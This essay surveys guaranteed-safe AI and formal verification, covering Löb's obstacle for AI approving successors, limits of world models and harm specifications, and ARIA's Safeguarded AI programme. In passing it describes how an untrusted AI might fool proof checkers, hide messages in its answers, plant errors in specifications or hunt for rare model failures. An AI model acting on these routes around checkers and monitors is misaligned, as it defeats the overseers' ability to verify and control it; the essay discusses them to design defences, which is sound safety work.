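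Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a checker applies its rules correctly, which is different from proving that the rules are consistent. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a second checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library, and Carneiro has begun to prove that it implements Lean's logic faithfully.

A safety proof can also rely on weaker axioms than most of mathematics does. The proof that $x$ never equals 7, for example, needs only elementary arithmetic. An inconsistency in ZFC alone wouldn't undermine a safety proof written in Peano arithmetic.

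In practice, mistakes in the code and in the theorem's statement are a bigger worry than inconsistent axioms. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to find and fix some bugs in Lean, but thinks the main danger is that someone will translate the intended theorem into Lean incorrectly. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

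Bugs may matter more for safety proofs than for mathematics, though. A mathematician rarely wants to deceive the checker, whereas an untrusted AI might search for a fault that lets a false proof through. Using several independently written checkers makes this harder, since a false proof has to get past all of them. The same approach would work for the auditable certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers to produce. It doesn't protect against a wrong specification, because every checker would test the same wrong statement.

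### Approving a successor

The second theorem causes a further problem for an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Before it can build a more capable successor that follows the same rule, it must prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't predict the successor's actions, so it needs the general principle that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe.

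Löb's theorem blocks this step. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The theorem follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove S.
3. If T does not prove S, adding "S is false" creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
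4. By the second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Hence T proves S.

So if T proved the general principle for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem. An AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if its own theory proves the weaker one reliable, but then each generation has a weaker theory than the last. A reply in the forum thread *Does Gödel's incompleteness theorem apply to AGI safety?* calls incompleteness "an issue, but not an insurmountable one" and notes that most of the work on it concerns Löb's theorem.

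A fixed external checker avoids the obstacle. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, every generation submits its successor's code and proof to the same human-written checker. T can prove that the hardware releases only actions with a valid safety proof, since this is a fact about the hardware. The people who chose T then infer "this is safe" from "T proves this safe", so T never has to prove its own soundness. They have to trust T, but no more for the hundredth generation than for the first.

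The obstacle would return if the AI could replace the checker or change its axioms based on a proof in T. Under the 2023 proposal, a meta-contract could instead require a vote on such a change. The voters would need their own reasons to trust the new system.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar reasoning to argue that an AI system can have at most two of three properties. Their systems may answer "don't know", and they define the properties as follows:

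- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always finishes, uses no randomness, and has the task of saying whether programs halt. As in the example from Melo and colleagues, a program runs A on its own code, loops forever if A answers that the program halts, and otherwise stops immediately. An accurate A can't answer that the program halts, because the program would then loop forever. So the program does halt, and anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove it in a few lines. A can't give that answer, so it isn't human-level. A similar construction works for programs that enter harmful states, provided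 that A always finishes and doesn't enter such states itself.

Limiting the running time doesn't remove the problem, even though it is decidable whether a program halts within a given limit. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably does not halt within it. The proof is short for someone who trusts A, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost as long as the limit.

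"Human-level" is a demanding standard here, since missing one problem is enough to fail it. The comparison also favors the person, because the program consults only A. A program that asked a particular mathematician whether it halts, and then did the opposite, would defeat the mathematician in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't claim humans are superior in general, and that A may still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

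The theorem doesn't block either proposal, because neither needs a single component with all three properties. The proof checker has to be accurate and trusted, but human-level reasoning can be left to the AI that searches for proofs, which nobody has to trust. Together they still fail to approve some safe programs, including self-referential ones like this. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that calls back to the same system may become plausible as AI grows more general. An agent might well ask the model that verifies it to review a plan, but the agent would have little legitimate reason to misbehave whenever the plan passed.

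Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities. Suppose a system always finishes, and either abstains or states a program's probability of halting to within 0.25 of the true value. Then there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 on which the system always abstains. GS AI's bounds are easier to provide, because an upper bound on risk can be far too high and still be correct. If a verifier can establish nothing about a program, it can report an upper bound of 1, and the operator then refuses to run the program.

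## Specifications and world models: the limits that do not come from logic

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a safety proof must start from a description of the world and of what counts as harm, and that nobody will be able to supply these in the near term for the most serious AI threats. Four of his five limitations concern these descriptions and how they relate to real machines. The other is about whether AI will help in time. Dickson accepts that engineers can prove a good deal about programs, and the essay does not appeal to Gödel, Turing or Rice. Omohundro raised the halting problem in a comment under the essay, but only to explain why it doesn't matter for systems that people design to be verifiable.

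### Proofs about a model

The first limitation is that a proof covers a physical system only as far as its symbols describe that system. Dickson's main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool on part of the lander's computer system to prove that the design had no bugs for any permitted input. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even what would happen if a transistor failed. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

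Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, makes a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a developer proves a system safe relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world, so "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather people list the dangers and explain directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

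Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This fairly answers anyone who prefers testing, since testers assume that the inputs they try resemble those the system will meet, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be dangerous only in a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the world only well enough for one plan to work, while a verifier has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

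A commenter under Dickson's essay pointed to ACAS X, which warns aircraft of collisions, as an existing system that comes fairly close to GS AI. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published a formal verification of ACAS X in 2015. Another commenter noted that the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The engineers used simulation to analyse many of the issues that the proof brought to light. The proof was useful even though it didn't guarantee that aircraft would never collide.

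### How modelling errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubt about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for $n$ steps relative to the model, and at each step the chance of the model going wrong for the first time is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

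For a controller that acts once a second, this gives the following assured probabilities:

| Chance of a modelling error per step | After 1 day | After 11.6 days (a million steps) | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.92 | 0.37 | about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

The true probability of safety may be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm. But even a model with only one error in a million steps gives almost no assurance of safety over a year.

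It is also hard to know $\varepsilon$. If errors occur independently at a constant rate, about 35 days without one would support a figure of $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. Supporting $10^{-9}$ would take about 95 years, or 35 days with a thousand copies of the system running in parallel.

Dickson expects guarantees to last only "over short periods of time". GS AI author Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that short guarantees can still be useful, because the operator can verify the system again before each new period. But under the formula, multiplying the assured probabilities for twelve days gives the same result as a single twelve-day guarantee. Repeated verification therefore reduces the total risk only if operators use what they have observed to correct the model, or stop the system when the model no longer fits.

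A run-time monitor can do the second of these by comparing observations with the model's predictions and handing control to a backup if they diverge. Ammann describes a design with two controllers. The advanced controller may act only while the system stays in a region from which a simpler, more conservative controller could still bring it to safety. The verifier then needs to check only about two steps ahead.

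Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection doesn't work, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. But a monitor has to detect the problem while there is still time to recover, so it would be much more useful for a power grid drifting towards overload than for a laboratory that has just released a virus.

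### Complex systems and missing data

The second limitation Dickson describes is that the worst threats involve systems too complex to model. His main example is the GS AI proposal to screen DNA orders. He argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

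The third limitation is that even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map takes up 1,400 terabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that level of detail would take up more than a billion. One of the scientists thought a whole-brain map was unlikely within the next few decades.

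These figures would be decisive if a safety proof had to predict exactly what will happen. Ammann replies that the model only needs to be a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. Suppose a factory robot's arm stops within half a second of detecting someone nearby, and nobody in the factory moves faster than 3 metres per second. If the arm detects a person who is at least 1.5 metres beyond its reach, it will have stopped by the time they can touch it. This proof covers every movement up to that speed, so no one has to map a person's brain to predict which movement they will choose.

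It is hard to make such a model narrow enough to be useful. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but nobody can prove any interesting system safe relative to it. The factory robot shows that useful over-approximations are sometimes feasible, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in calling that claim "risible", but the examples for harder problems are much less convincing. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But as Ammann acknowledges, the simulation has no certified error bound, so it is evidence that simple models can work well, not that they are sound.

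For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any protein encoded by a DNA sequence could help a virus enter a human cell. This means modelling each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

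It would replace an impossible simulation with a very difficult one, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a sequence directly into a human cell, in which case the virus's ability to enter is irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues also want their screening service to reject sequences that could help produce toxic chemicals, which can cause harm without infecting anyone.

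Omohundro proposes a DNA synthesiser that would make a sequence only if a recognised authority, such as a biosafety board, had signed it cryptographically. The machine would erase its keys if someone tampered with it. The proof would cover only the machine's lock, so nobody would have to prove what the DNA does in a body. This is far more practical, but the board could still approve something dangerous, and researchers would have to wait for permission to make anything new.

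Omohundro says critics misread the 2023 proposal if they thought it involved predicting which sequences are safe. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, said it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But the misreading is understandable, since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that a biochemical design AI would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

### Specifying harm

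Even with a good world model, someone has to define what the system must avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. They consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises against it (Goodhart's law).

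Misinformation raises a similar problem. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. The developer also can't know whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so it isn't clear whose reactions the world model should include.

Ammann largely agrees about chatbots and doesn't think GS AI is a promising way to make them safe. The approach suits problems that scientists understand well and that don't depend on what particular individuals do, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. In these settings, the specification can list the states the system must not enter instead of defining harm in general.

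This is a large concession, because much of the concern about advanced AI involves systems that talk to people and act in open-ended settings. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI when arguing that they are important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protected power, water and computer systems from attack. That would make AI less dangerous, though it would not prove that any chatbot is safe.

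Specifying harm can be difficult even when only computers are involved. A commenter who supports proof-carrying code gave Dickson's readers an example. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe the bugs in every system the program might contact.

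Omohundro's strategy is to protect the systems that an AI could attack. A server's owner can try to prove that the server behaves correctly whatever requests it receives. This specification is manageable because it concerns one known program, but people would have to replace vulnerable software almost everywhere. No comparable fix would protect human readers from manipulation.

Ammann offers a partial safeguard against an AI that hides messages in its answers. The verifier could require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most design problems have many acceptable solutions, so for these Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI can convey through its choice of solution.

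### Design rules and adversaries

Omohundro replies to the first limitation that engineers already build reliable things in a complicated world. Few of the roughly five million bridges fall down, because engineers follow tested design rules. If they wrote these rules in Lean, a proof checker could confirm that an AI's design followed them. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

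Another commenter replied that these rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still failed. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful AI adversary, and argues that designers should therefore model possible attacks too.

Omohundro's own example, an attack called Rowhammer, shows how demanding this is. A program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until electrical interference changes the bits stored nearby, which attackers can use to extract cryptographic keys. A proof that treats memory as perfectly reliable ones and zeros remains valid, but the chip no longer behaves as the proof assumes. He wants designers to model the electrical effects too, which would deal with Rowhammer but not with an effect nobody has discovered.

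Adversaries also undermine the calculation with $\varepsilon$. A model might be wrong in only one situation in a billion under ordinary use, but an AI that searches for that situation could cause it on the first day. The bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ accounts for such a search, and observing the system in ordinary use can't establish that it does.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson's fifth limitation applies even if the model and specification are right. Someone who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that the proof describes the actual machine. The machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and finding out could mean taking it apart. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware it runs on. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous physical inspections, which AI companies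 are unlikely to accept.

Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the system since, if the hardware is secure against tampering. This would make routine checks much easier. People would still need to trust whoever made the hardware, because a chip with a backdoor could hold a valid key.

Ammann has since listed the problem as open in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, writing that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question "and not some other system". Existing work on secure computing and supply chains is relevant, but researchers still have to adapt it.

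### AI assistance in 2026

The fourth limitation is that AI won't help enough until it is too late. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that an AI might need to reach the level of AGI before it could turn its own knowledge into code. Dickson argues that even an AGI wouldn't help enough, because he defines it as equivalent to a human expert, and experts have already spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology. He therefore expects major help only from superintelligence, and by then the danger would have arrived.

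Dickson thought in 2024 that AI would probably improve the search for proofs, and it has done so dramatically. AI systems have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, in 2026, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown reports that machines have verified the latter proof. It is now hard to doubt that AI can find difficult proofs, but this does not show that it will find one for every large piece of software.

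These results also weaken Dickson's argument from past effort. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so the failure of many human experts was a poor guide to what AI could do. But in mathematics, a proof checker can test an attempted proof in seconds or hours without an experiment, while in biology, someone has to compare a model of a human cell with real cells to find out whether it is accurate.

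Mathematics also provides evidence for Dickson's view that the difficulty lies in the specification. Novaknown found machine-checked files that state the wrong theorem, even though mathematical objects have exact definitions. Translating "do no harm" into formal language is probably much harder.

Ammann expects AI to help here too, by drafting parts of a world model and finding surprising cases that reveal mistakes in a specification. People would still review the result, since an untrusted AI might introduce errors deliberately. In the 2026 plan, Ammann writes, in terms close to Dickson's, that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and check.

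### ARIA's programme

The plan is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded it, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. By April 2025 it had nine teams working on such guarantees for safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

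The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says ARIA cancelled the next phase of a strand that would have trained specialised AI for the work, because frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to supply many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to tools for writing models and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, one aim of these tools is to let people "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications, the ability that Hatfield-Dodds doubts.

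ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than general-purpose chat, on the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. The page says rapid progress falsified that hypothesis. Ammann adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely.

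The change is consistent with the objections, since a program is much easier to model than a power grid or a human body. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android phones. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. But those components took a great deal of human labour, and their proofs concerned software.

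The remaining work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA's page lists no measured safety results from this or the other projects. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.
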